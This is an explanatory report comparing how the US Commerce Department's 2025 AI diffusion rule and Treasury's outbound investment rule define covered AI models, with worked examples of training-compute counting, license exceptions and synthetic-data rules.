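# How US export-control and outbound-investment rules define the AI systems they cover

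## The two rules and the terms they use

The United States uses export controls and outbound investment controls to try to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries and intelligence services. Export controls limit the machines, software and technical knowledge that people may send abroad, while outbound investment controls limit which foreign companies they may invest in. The United States has used export controls for decades, but its outbound investment program began only in January 2025. Both sets of controls gained a definition of the AI systems they covered that month. The two definitions used the same unit of measurement but otherwise had little in common.

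The export-control definition came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, tightened existing controls on AI chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training. The investment definition is in the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), known as the outbound rule, which restricts US investment in Chinese companies that work on certain AI systems, semiconductors and quantum technologies.

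### What an export control does

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are built around the Commerce Control List. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, the list identifies items that Commerce can require a license to export. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The diffusion rule's entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, rather than equipment or software.

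An exporter first checks whether an item fits an entry on the list, then whether that entry requires a license for the destination country. If it does, the exporter checks whether a license exception applies. If none does, the exporter applies to BIS for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a policy announced in advance, often a presumption of approval or denial.

Under the diffusion rule, a US developer would have needed a license to put controlled weights on a customer's servers in any foreign country, unless an exception applied. A Japanese company in Tokyo could have received the weights without a license if it had certain security measures in place, because Japan was one of 18 places outside the United States that BIS trusted to prevent diversion, the leakage of an item to someone who should not have it. The exception did not cover a Brazilian company in São Paulo, and BIS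 would have presumed against granting the license.

"Export" has a wide meaning in this law. A reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within the same foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export". Uploading model weights to a foreign server also counts as an export. Using a model over the internet is different because questions and answers cross the border but the weights do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed no new restrictions on this kind of access, whether through apps or programming interfaces. BIS has since announced a separate rule on remote use of the chips themselves, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

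### What an outbound investment control does

The outbound rule imposes duties on a "US person", meaning a citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. The other party is a "covered foreign person", typically a Chinese company engaged in an activity Treasury has listed, such as developing certain kinds of AI system. The current rule covers only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company can count as Chinese if it is headquartered or legally registered in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. The rule also covers some companies that only hold a stake in a developer engaged in a listed activity, if more than half of their revenue, or of another key financial measure, is attributable to that developer.

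Only some dealings between the two parties are covered transactions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists the main ones: buying equity, certain lending, joint ventures, building new operations in China, and joining a foreign fund that the investor knows is likely to invest there. Treasury made an exception for publicly traded securities, so an American can ordinarily buy shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange. The rule targets investments that bring more than cash, because Treasury regarded the management help, contacts and prestige that venture investors often supply as part of the danger.

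A covered transaction is either prohibited or notifiable. An investor can make a notifiable transaction but must report it to Treasury within 30 days of completing it. Investors cannot apply for a license, although Treasury can exempt a transaction in the national interest. Treasury does not review deals one by one the way the US government reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses.

Investors must classify the Chinese company themselves, usually as outsiders. An exporter of weights normally has the training records or can ask the developer for them, but a venture fund in California may have only the founder's account of how a model in Hangzhou was trained. The rule therefore uses a knowledge standard, which holds investors to what they knew and what they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", including asking for contractual assurances. If a deal turns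 out to have been prohibited, Treasury can order the investor to sell the stake.

By October 2026, about 21 months after the program began, Treasury had received about 100 notifications of investments in semiconductors and AI, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of the program's effect, since it excludes deals that investors dropped because of the ban.

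### The legal authorities

Commerce acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the President to control exports and gives Commerce most of the duties, including keeping the control list, issuing licenses and investigating violations. Congress advised in the act that controls should be tailored to core technologies that could pose a serious threat, and that the government should keep assessing the controls' effect on American technological leadership. BIS cited both points when it explained why it was controlling only the most advanced models and making exceptions for allies.

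Treasury's outbound-investment program began without a statute of its own. President Biden created it with Executive Order 14105 of August 9, 2023, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order declared an emergency over efforts by "countries of concern" to develop technologies critical to military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, as presidents did in August 2024 and August 2025. In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), whose provisions run for seven years.

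The agencies also made their rules differently. Treasury published an outline in August 2023 and a full draft in June 2024, and received 60 comment letters on the outline and more than 40 on the draft before it settled the text. BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and comments were due on May 15, the day most of its requirements were to start binding exporters.

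### Weights, training and powers of ten

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture. Before training, the model produces nonsense. During training, computers run large quantities of data through the model, score the results, and slightly adjust the weights, which are numbers used in the operations, so that the next results score better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The final weights can be stored as ordinary computer files.

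BIS singled out the weights because the rest of a model is comparatively easy to get. Architectures and supporting code are often public or possible to reverse engineer, but producing new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Copying stolen weights takes no special equipment, and anyone with a copy can more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon.

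Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Even a slow cluster of chips can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

The totals are so large that the rules express them as powers of ten. The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take just under three days to perform 10^23 operations and almost eight years to perform 10^26.

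A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It is practical for regulators because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, so they can estimate whether a model will exceed the threshold before anyone knows what the model can do. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and left open the possibility of using better measures later.

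### Why the agencies needed different definitions

Commerce had to identify a file that might leave the country, so its definition applies to a particular set of weights, regardless of the owner's line of business. A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and "closed-weight" if not. BIS left open-weight models out because a license requirement would achieve very little for a file that anyone can download.

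Treasury had to identify a company by what it develops, because only money needs to cross a border and the AI system may never leave the building where it was made. Publishing a system's weights does not exempt a company from the rule, because the investor's money and advice still help it build the next system. Treasury also had reason to worry about companies whose systems are small but have military or surveillance uses, so it added an end-use test that covers a system based on what it is designed or intended to do, regardless of its training compute.

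Three invented cases show how the two rules can produce different results. A Chinese start-up trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. The diffusion rule does not control the weights, because they are public and the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the outbound rule prohibits a US venture fund from buying a stake in the start-up. A second Chinese company uses 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of Commerce's threshold, to train an image-recognition model for military targeting. The outbound rule still prohibits investment in the company because of the model's end use. An American laboratory trains a closed-weight model with 3 × 10^26 operations. ECCN 4E091 covers the weights unless an equally capable open-weight model exists, but the outbound rule does not apply to investment in the laboratory because the laboratory is not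 Chinese.

| | Diffusion rule (Commerce) | Outbound rule (Treasury) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The weights of an AI model | A Chinese company or person that develops an AI system |
| Test | Training compute, for closed-weight models only | End use or training compute; either is enough |
| Numbers | 10^26 operations or more | Prohibited: more than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the training data are primarily biological sequences. Notifiable: more than 10^23 |
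| Consequence | A license for export to any country, with exceptions | A ban on the investment, or a duty to report it |
| Status, December 2026 | Still on the books, but Commerce does not enforce it | In force; Treasury has proposed a replacement |

### Where the two rules stand

Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. A year later GAO found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, so it remained legally in effect even though Commerce treated it as rescinded. Commerce nevertheless used its export powers to control models again in June 2026, when it named two models of the AI company Anthropic without giving a general definition. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discusses the informal licensing system that has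 developed since.

Treasury's definition is still law but may soon be replaced. Under the COINS Act, the existing regulations stay in force until Treasury issues new ones, which are due by March 13, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. Treasury published its proposal in October 2026. It would ban investment in covered developers of any "super intelligence system", whatever the system's end use or compute, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The phrase is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Official documents from late 2026 often shorten it to "SI".

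The main dates are these:

- **August 13, 2018:** The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
- **August 9, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14105 on outbound investment.
- **January 2, 2025:** The outbound rule takes effect.
- **January 13, 2025:** The diffusion rule takes effect, with compliance due from May 15.
- **May 13, 2025:** Commerce announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule.
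- **December 18, 2025:** The COINS Act becomes law.
- **June 12, 2026:** Commerce uses export controls against two named Anthropic models.
- **October 22, 2026:** Treasury proposes new outbound investment rules, with comments due by December 7.

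## What Commerce's diffusion rule counted as controlled model weights

The diffusion rule's entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, is headed "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Three technical notes define parameters and operations, and two other notes cover exclusions. BIS did not define "artificial intelligence model".

### The wording of the entry

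The first technical note defines parameters, which it also calls model weights, as any values learned during training. This includes biases, which are learned numbers that a model adds to a result instead of multiplying by it. The definition excludes numbers that developers choose, such as how many layers the model has, as well as the architecture, code and training data. The entry sets no minimum quantity, so an exporter could not have avoided it by sending a model's weights in pieces.

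BIS also added "model weights" to the general definitions in section 772.1 of the EAR, because the term appears in several parts of the regulations, but that addition only refers readers to ECCN 4E091. In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, BIS quoted a different description from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order described weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". Unlike the technical note, this definition does not require the model to have learned the parameters, so it would include a scaling factor that an engineer sets by hand inside a network. President Trump revoked the order a week after the diffusion rule took effect, but this did not change ECCN 4E091, which has its own definition.

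The missing definition of an AI model probably mattered little. In the preamble, BIS described AI models as software programs made up of a series of mathematical operations. That description fits a great many programs, but very few of them took close to 10^26 operations to train. The entry also has no limit on subject or purpose, so it would have covered a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations just as it covered a chatbot. BIS called the controlled models "dual-use" in its summary of the rule, but the entry does not use the term, so an exporter did not have to decide whether a model had military uses.

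BIS described the threshold inconsistently. The entry covers models trained with 10^26 operations "or more", but several passages of the preamble say "more than" 10^26. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) repeats the preamble's version, as does some other legal commentary. The text of a regulation prevails over its preamble, so "or more" is correct. The difference matters only for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, and nobody can count training operations that precisely.

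The count of training operations covered the initial run, fine-tuning and other later training, and the other two technical notes set out the method. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, a checkpoint saved before the halfway point has used fewer than 10^26, so under the wording of the entry its weights were not controlled. The entry also excluded published weights and the weights of closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model.

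### Why BIS controlled weights and not code or access

BIS's case for controlling weights depended on its controls on chips. BIS reasoned that a foreign military with only the architecture and code of an American model would have to train its own weights. The chip controls were meant to prevent that training, and the weight control was meant to stop the military from obtaining weights that somebody else had trained.

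BIS also worried that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, and that further copying would then be hard to stop. It wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread abroad, which it expected to happen eventually.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. In a report on protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, the research organization RAND noted that a company can keep its weights in one place and secure them, whereas its insights are distributed. This supports BIS's choice to control weights, but it left a gap, because ECCN 4E091 did not cover the techniques an engineer can take to a new job. BIS knew that these techniques were valuable. It attributed part of the lead of closed models over open ones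 to proprietary algorithmic advances, and its security standards for data centers required the same protection for "proprietary techniques" as for weights.

The rule controlled where model weights were located. It added no restrictions on using a model remotely, because BIS wanted people around the world to keep benefiting from the most advanced models. BIS's guidelines for "validated end users" (data-center operators approved in advance to receive chips) allowed them to rent out computers for running models and to offer access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Both would stay permitted unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Older prohibitions, such as those on helping foreign weapons programs, still applied. Remote access became disputed in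 June 2026, when Commerce restricted two named models.

BIS did regulate interfaces because they could be used to steal the weights. Facilities that stored controlled weights abroad would have had to cap how fast each interface could send out data. If the cap still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the facility could have offered access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which can be sent out in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second. A busy chatbot service sends out more than that as text.

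### Licenses and the exception for trusted companies

The license requirement applied worldwide, even to the closest US allies, so that BIS could grant an exception and attach security conditions to it. BIS did not aim to review each shipment to those allies.

The only exception for weights was License Exception AIA, short for Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had three conditions:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed destination, meaning the United States or one of the 18 other places that BIS trusted.
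- The recipient was not located in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.
- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

The same exception covered advanced chips, but a company could receive chips under it only in a listed destination, whereas it could receive weights in most of the world. An American laboratory could therefore have used the exception to send weights to its own data center in India, but not the chips needed to run them.

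The security standards were based on FedRAMP High, the strictest set of requirements for cloud services that hold the US government's unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The rooms holding the servers could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used. The operator had to vet its staff and run a program against insider threats, and it could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or military of China or another embargoed country.

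These standards would have become binding on January 15, 2026, eight months after most of the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, judged the requirements for weights lighter overall than leaked drafts had suggested.

An exporter that could not use the exception had to apply for a license, and BIS gave conflicting accounts of how it would treat the application. In one passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to every application involving controlled weights. On the next page, it wrote that it would presume approval for listed destinations and denial for all others. The regulation itself sets a presumption of denial for end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed destinations and no presumption for anyone else.

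Lawyers passed these differences on to their clients. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) told readers to expect a presumption of denial for every application, while National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) told them to expect approval for listed countries and denial elsewhere. Perkins Coie followed the regulation and said the outcome depended on where the recipient was headquartered.

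The worldwide license requirement would also have applied to deemed exports, such as showing the weights to a foreign engineer in an American laboratory, but BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed destination. The United States was on the list and the exemption did not exclude any nationality, so a laboratory in San Francisco could have let an Indian or Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights. The exemption did not clearly cover visiting researchers or short-term interns, so the laboratory might have needed a license before showing them the weights.

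### Models trained outside the United States

Foreign developers could not avoid the control simply by training abroad. The EAR contain several foreign direct product rules, which apply US export controls to certain items made in other countries with US technology, and BIS added one for model weights in section 734.9(l). The rule treated a data center as a "plant" and its chips and servers as "major components". If those chips or servers were themselves under US controls on advanced computing, any weights they produced that fit ECCN 4E091 were also controlled, wherever they went next.

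Suppose a French company had trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10^26 operations, using chips covered by these controls. It could have kept the weights on its own servers and used them without a license, since nothing would have been exported, reexported or transferred. It could also have copied them to its own office in Singapore under License Exception AIA, if the storage there was secure enough. Selling a copy to a Singaporean company would have required a BIS license, even if no American was involved in the sale, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

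The company could not have removed the weights from US jurisdiction by training them further on uncontrolled hardware. A note to the rule covered foreign weights that someone had fine-tuned or quantized (stored less precisely to save space). BIS believed that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. But because the rule depended on the chips, it would not have covered a developer with enough advanced chips outside US jurisdiction.

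*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, raised a different objection. The rule did not control published weights, so it gave countries outside the trusted list a reason to turn to open-source AI, a field in which China was presenting itself as a patron. That would have worked against BIS's aim of keeping advanced AI within a US-controlled system. Publishing the weights would have been little use to a developer that wanted to sell its model privately, though, because competitors would have received them too.

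### Red flag 28 and the cloud providers

A foreign company might also have rented American computers, trained a model on them and taken the weights home. BIS tried to prevent this with "red flag 28", one of the warning signs in its compliance guidance that an exporter should look into before going ahead with a transaction. It concerned companies that sell computing services to help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091, when the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to obtain one. A provider that did neither might have aided and abetted a violation if the customer exported the weights illegally.

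In the preamble, BIS gave the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary that rents a cluster in the United States and receives the weights from the cloud provider when training ends. Both the subsidiary and the provider are in the United States, so handing over the weights is not in itself an export to the parent. BIS was concerned that the subsidiary would then send them abroad, which takes very little effort. The lawyers' article in National Law Review warned that the red flag could vastly expand the EAR, depending on how the incoming Trump administration interpreted it, because it concerned a service sold by one company in the United States to another.

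Few providers would have had such a customer. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A provider renting out that many chips can estimate the size of the training run from its own records, but it may not know about training the customer did elsewhere.

BIS also used ECCN 4E091's training-compute threshold in its chip controls. Companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent them to anyone outside the listed destinations for training a model above that threshold. Validated end users needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside those destinations or for a company based outside them. They could fine-tune an existing one without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in its original training.

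### A worked example

An American laboratory trains a closed model in the United States with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published model is as capable. It wants to put copies in the Netherlands, which is a listed destination, and then in India, which is not. Under the rule as written, with the security standards in force, it would have gone through these steps:

1. **Classification.** The weights are values learned in training, the compute is twice the threshold, and neither exclusion applies. ECCN 4E091 covers the file.
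2. **Use at home.** The laboratory can copy the weights between its data centers in Iowa and Virginia without a license, because nothing leaves the country. Its permanent foreign employees can work with them under the deemed-export exemption.
3. **The copy in the Netherlands.** Uploading the file to a Dutch server is an export and requires a license unless the exception applies. The laboratory has its headquarters in the United States, so it can use License Exception AIA for its own Dutch data center if the facility meets the security standards. A Dutch customer with a facility that meets them can receive a copy on the same terms.
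4. **The copy in India.** Copying the file from the Dutch server to an Indian one is a reexport, and the worldwide license requirement applies again. If the recipient is the laboratory's own Indian subsidiary and the storage is secure, the exception still applies. If the recipient is an Indian company, the exception does not apply and BIS presumes against a license, however good the company's security is.
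5. **A later handover within India.** If the subsidiary gives the weights to an Indian company in the same city, it makes an in-country transfer. This requires its own license, again with a presumption of denial.

The outcome is less certain for some variations on the example, mostly because of the conflicts between the regulation and the preamble.

| Recipient of the weights | License Exception AIA | Policy on a license application |
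|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own data center in India, below the security standards | Not available | No presumption in the regulation; denial according to the preamble |
| The laboratory's own servers in China | Not available | The same conflict |
| A company with its headquarters in London and an Indian parent | Available on a literal reading of the regulation; not available according to the preamble | Presumption of denial |

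BIS allowed the exception for a company whose headquarters *or* ultimate parent was in a listed destination, so an American laboratory's Indian subsidiary qualified. Read literally, this wording also covered an Indian group's London subsidiary. That is a hard case, because BIS wrote in the preamble that a company with a parent outside the listed destinations could not use the exception.

The Indian company that was refused a copy in step 4 could still have used the model through an API. The diffusion rule would not have required a license for the laboratory to sell that access, whether the model ran on servers in the Netherlands or in the laboratory's own data center in India.

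## How training operations were counted

An exporter whose model was near the 10^26-operation threshold had to know which operations to count. Technical Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 defines operations and gives a worked example. Technical Note 3 covers synthetic data, which is training data generated by another AI model. Treasury's outbound rule used a similar unit but gave no method for counting it.

### The formula 6ND

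The count includes pre-training, the initial run in which a language model typically learns to predict text, and later training such as fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. It excludes the work of collecting and curating the training data.

BIS illustrated the count with a model that has a single "densely connected" layer, in which every input connects to every output. With I inputs and O outputs, the layer has N = I × O weights, one for each connection.

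Training handles each data point in two passes. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total for the output. Engineers call this pair of operations a multiply-accumulate. The forward pass performs one multiply-accumulate for each weight, so a model with N weights takes 2N operations per data point.

In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. This takes two multiply-accumulates for each weight. One combines the output's error with the input, to find how much the weight contributed to the error. The other combines the error with the weight, to find how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Together they make 4N operations. (A model with only one layer has no layer before it and could skip passing the error back, but the figure is right for most layers of a large network.)

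Each data point therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations, and a data set of D points takes 6ND. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so it needs 36 operations per data point and 36,000 for a thousand points.

The example also shows that BIS counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, although many chips can perform it with one instruction. Counting instructions instead of mathematical operations can therefore halve a total. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), a survey of how much computation AI models use, found that many papers do not specify which they count.

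For a language model, a data point is a token, a word or part of a word. Researchers use the same formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, calculates training compute as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. A developer that trains on the same 10 trillion tokens four times would count 40 trillion.

Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

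6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The model is 4 percent below the threshold, so ECCN 4E091 does not cover its weights. The developer then fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.1 trillion tokens. This raises the total to 1.01 × 10^26, so the entry covers the new weights. It would also cover them if a customer did the fine-tuning, because Technical Note 2 includes "any subsequent training", whoever carries it out.

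A developer this close to the threshold could not have relied on 6ND alone, because Technical Note 2 requires a count of all relevant operations and the formula leaves some out. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with others in the same passage, and 6ND omits the multiplications in these comparisons that do not use a learned weight. These multiplications add roughly 6 × layers × width × passage length operations for each token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. If the model in the example has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 10^11 operations per token to the 2.4 × 10^12 given by 6N. This increase of about 4 percent brings the model to almost exactly 10^26 operations before any fine-tuning.

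### Synthetic data

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If BIS had counted only the new model's own training, a developer could have put much of the computation into the other model and stayed below the threshold.

Technical Note 3 applies when more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single generating model. The developer must then also count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights are unpublished too, the developer must add the operations used to train it. Different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions count as one generating model, so a developer cannot stay under ten percent by dividing the data generation among them.

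The ten percent is a share of operations, not of the data set. If a developer trains four times on 2 trillion synthetic tokens in a run of 40 trillion tokens, the synthetic share is 20 percent.

Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 250 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^25 operations. An unpublished model of the same size, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, generated 24 trillion of those tokens. Neither model reaches the threshold by itself, but the new model's count includes the training of both, which comes to 1.1 × 10^26. The developer must also add the operations used to generate the text. Generation needs only forward passes, and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives a figure of about 2ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, which adds another 1.2 × 10^25 here.

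The result changes with the share of synthetic data and with what the developer publishes:

| Synthetic share of the training operations | Published? | Total count | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Neither the data nor the generating model | 1.22 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 11 percent | Neither | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9 percent | Neither | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| 60 percent | The generating model's weights | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
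| 60 percent | The data | 6 × 10^25 | No |

Raising a generating model's share from 9 to 11 percent nearly doubles the count, although it hardly changes the model being trained. A developer could have avoided the control by keeping each generating model's share at or below ten percent, or by publishing the synthetic data and letting competitors use it.

The clause could also have covered very small models trained on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4.8 × 10^22 operations to train on a trillion tokens. If most of those tokens are unpublished output from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the small model's count is above 2 × 10^26 too, and ECCN 4E091 covers it unless one of the exclusions applies. The small model's developer might not know the larger model's training compute, since another company may have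 trained it and kept the figure secret, and Technical Note 3 has no method for estimating it.

The European Union's AI Act has no such ten percent trigger. Its Recital 111, quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning as part of the computation used for training.

BIS did not explain where curation ends and generation begins. Suppose a developer runs a model with 70 billion parameters over 40 trillion tokens of web text to select the best pages. This takes about 5.6 × 10^24 operations, which are not counted because they are curation. If the model rewrites the pages instead, its output looks like synthetic data. Translating pages or removing advertisements falls between the two.

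### Several generating models

If several unpublished models generated the data, the developer adds only the training operations of the model that used the most. Suppose two unrelated models, trained with 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, each supplied 20 percent of the training for a new model. The developer adds 5 × 10^25 operations for their training, not the combined 8 × 10^25.

BIS also prohibited counting any training operation twice. In its example, model A helps train models B and C, which both generate data for model D. The developer of D counts A's training once, even though it contributed to D through both B and C.

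This example is hard to square with the rule on several generating models. If the developer adds only the larger of B and C, A's training cannot enter the count twice in the first place. Suppose that none of the models is published and their own training took these amounts:

- A: 2 × 10^25 operations
- B: 3 × 10^25
- C: 2.5 × 10^25
- D: 4 × 10^25

Excluding the operations used to generate the data, D's developer gets a total of 9 × 10^25 by adding only the operations for A and B, or 1.15 × 10^26 by also adding those for C, with A counted once. The entry covers D's weights only if the higher count is used.

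BIS may have meant the largest-model rule only for generating models that pass 10 percent together but not individually, such as three models that supply 5 percent each. The developer would then add the operations of every model that passes 10 percent alone. But the wording does not limit the rule in this way, so a developer in this position would have needed to ask BIS.

### What Treasury told investors

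The outbound rule sets its thresholds in "computational operations", which the Treasury Department's draft explained only as "e.g., integer or floating-point operations". Treasury gave no formula and did not specify whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. If a Chinese founder reports 8 × 10^24 operations and has counted each multiply-accumulate as one, BIS's method, which counts it as two, gives 1.6 × 10^25. Investment in the company is prohibited at the higher figure but only notifiable at the lower one, assuming its systems have no prohibited end use.

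One commenter asked Treasury to clarify that the thresholds covered combined computing power, including the power used to train smaller component models or to generate inputs for the system. The commenter worried that a company could otherwise stay under a threshold by combining several small models. Treasury replied in the preamble that the thresholds refer to "aggregate or combined computing power". For a system made from smaller models, an investor should add up the computing power used to train each model and to combine them. For a model developed by transferring knowledge from another model, the investor should count the training of both. Treasury did not mention the computing power used to generate data with a model.

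Treasury's approach to distillation is stricter than BIS's in some cases. Suppose a Chinese start-up uses 10^22 operations to train a small model on the output of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. BIS's method adds only the operations used to generate the text, because the larger model's weights are public. Treasury's preamble has no exception for published models, so the total is above 3 × 10^25 and US investment in the start-up is prohibited. Treasury also set no minimum share, so it is unclear whether a model that gets 2 percent of its training data from another model is "based on the transfer of knowledge".

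| | Commerce | Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6ND, given as an example | None |
| Multiply-accumulate | Two operations | Not specified |
| Collecting and curating data | Not counted | Not specified |
| Training on another model's output | Other model's training counted above ten percent, unless the data or its weights are published | Both models' training counted |
| Combined models | Not specified | Sum of the components, plus the cost of combining them |
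| Counting an operation twice | Prohibited | Not specified |

Another commenter had asked Treasury to base its definition of an AI system on the EAR, so that companies could use their existing compliance procedures. Treasury declined, because the investment restrictions may need to cover less advanced technology than export controls do. BIS did not publish its technical notes until two months later. An investor can still estimate the count with 6ND. If a founder reports a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is well inside the range for a notifiable transaction.

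The count may soon stop mattering for new AI investments, because the ban that the Treasury Department proposed in October 2026 would apply regardless of a system's compute. But Treasury would keep applying the existing regulations to activities that took place while they were in force, so investors may still have to defend their estimates for past deals.

### Cases that Commerce's text settles

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, perhaps 50 billion out of a trillion. If such a model is trained on 40 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 2.4 × 10^26 operations when N is the total number of parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 when N is the number of active ones. The lower figure is correct under Technical Note 2 because the note counts the operations required for training, and unused parameters require almost none. BIS's example uses the total only because every weight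 in a dense layer is active. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also defines N as the number of active parameters. Even the lower figure would put the model in the prohibited range under Treasury's rule.

Developers can train models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets suitable chips work faster but does not change the count. Technical Note 2 has no adjustment for precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. BIS does account for precision in its chip controls, where a chip's "total processing performance" depends partly on the number of bits in each operation.

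Recomputation is a harder case. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6ND to 8ND, or from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26 operations for the 400-billion-parameter model. BIS told developers to count the required operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". Recomputation works around a hardware limitation, so the better reading is that the repeated operations do not count.

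Some developers measure hardware use instead. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU's guidelines and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed used. If that share includes repeated work, the total does too. An exporter could not safely have reused such a total for ECCN 4E091 without checking how the developer measured it.

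### Cases it leaves open

Developers sometimes restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, and they train many small models to choose settings for the large one. Suppose the successful run took 8 × 10^25 operations and abandoned runs took another 3 × 10^25. Technical Note 2 covers the operations "required" for training, which suggests a count of 8 × 10^25, since the final weights do not come from the abandoned runs. But BIS did not mention failed runs, and a stricter official could have argued that producing the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

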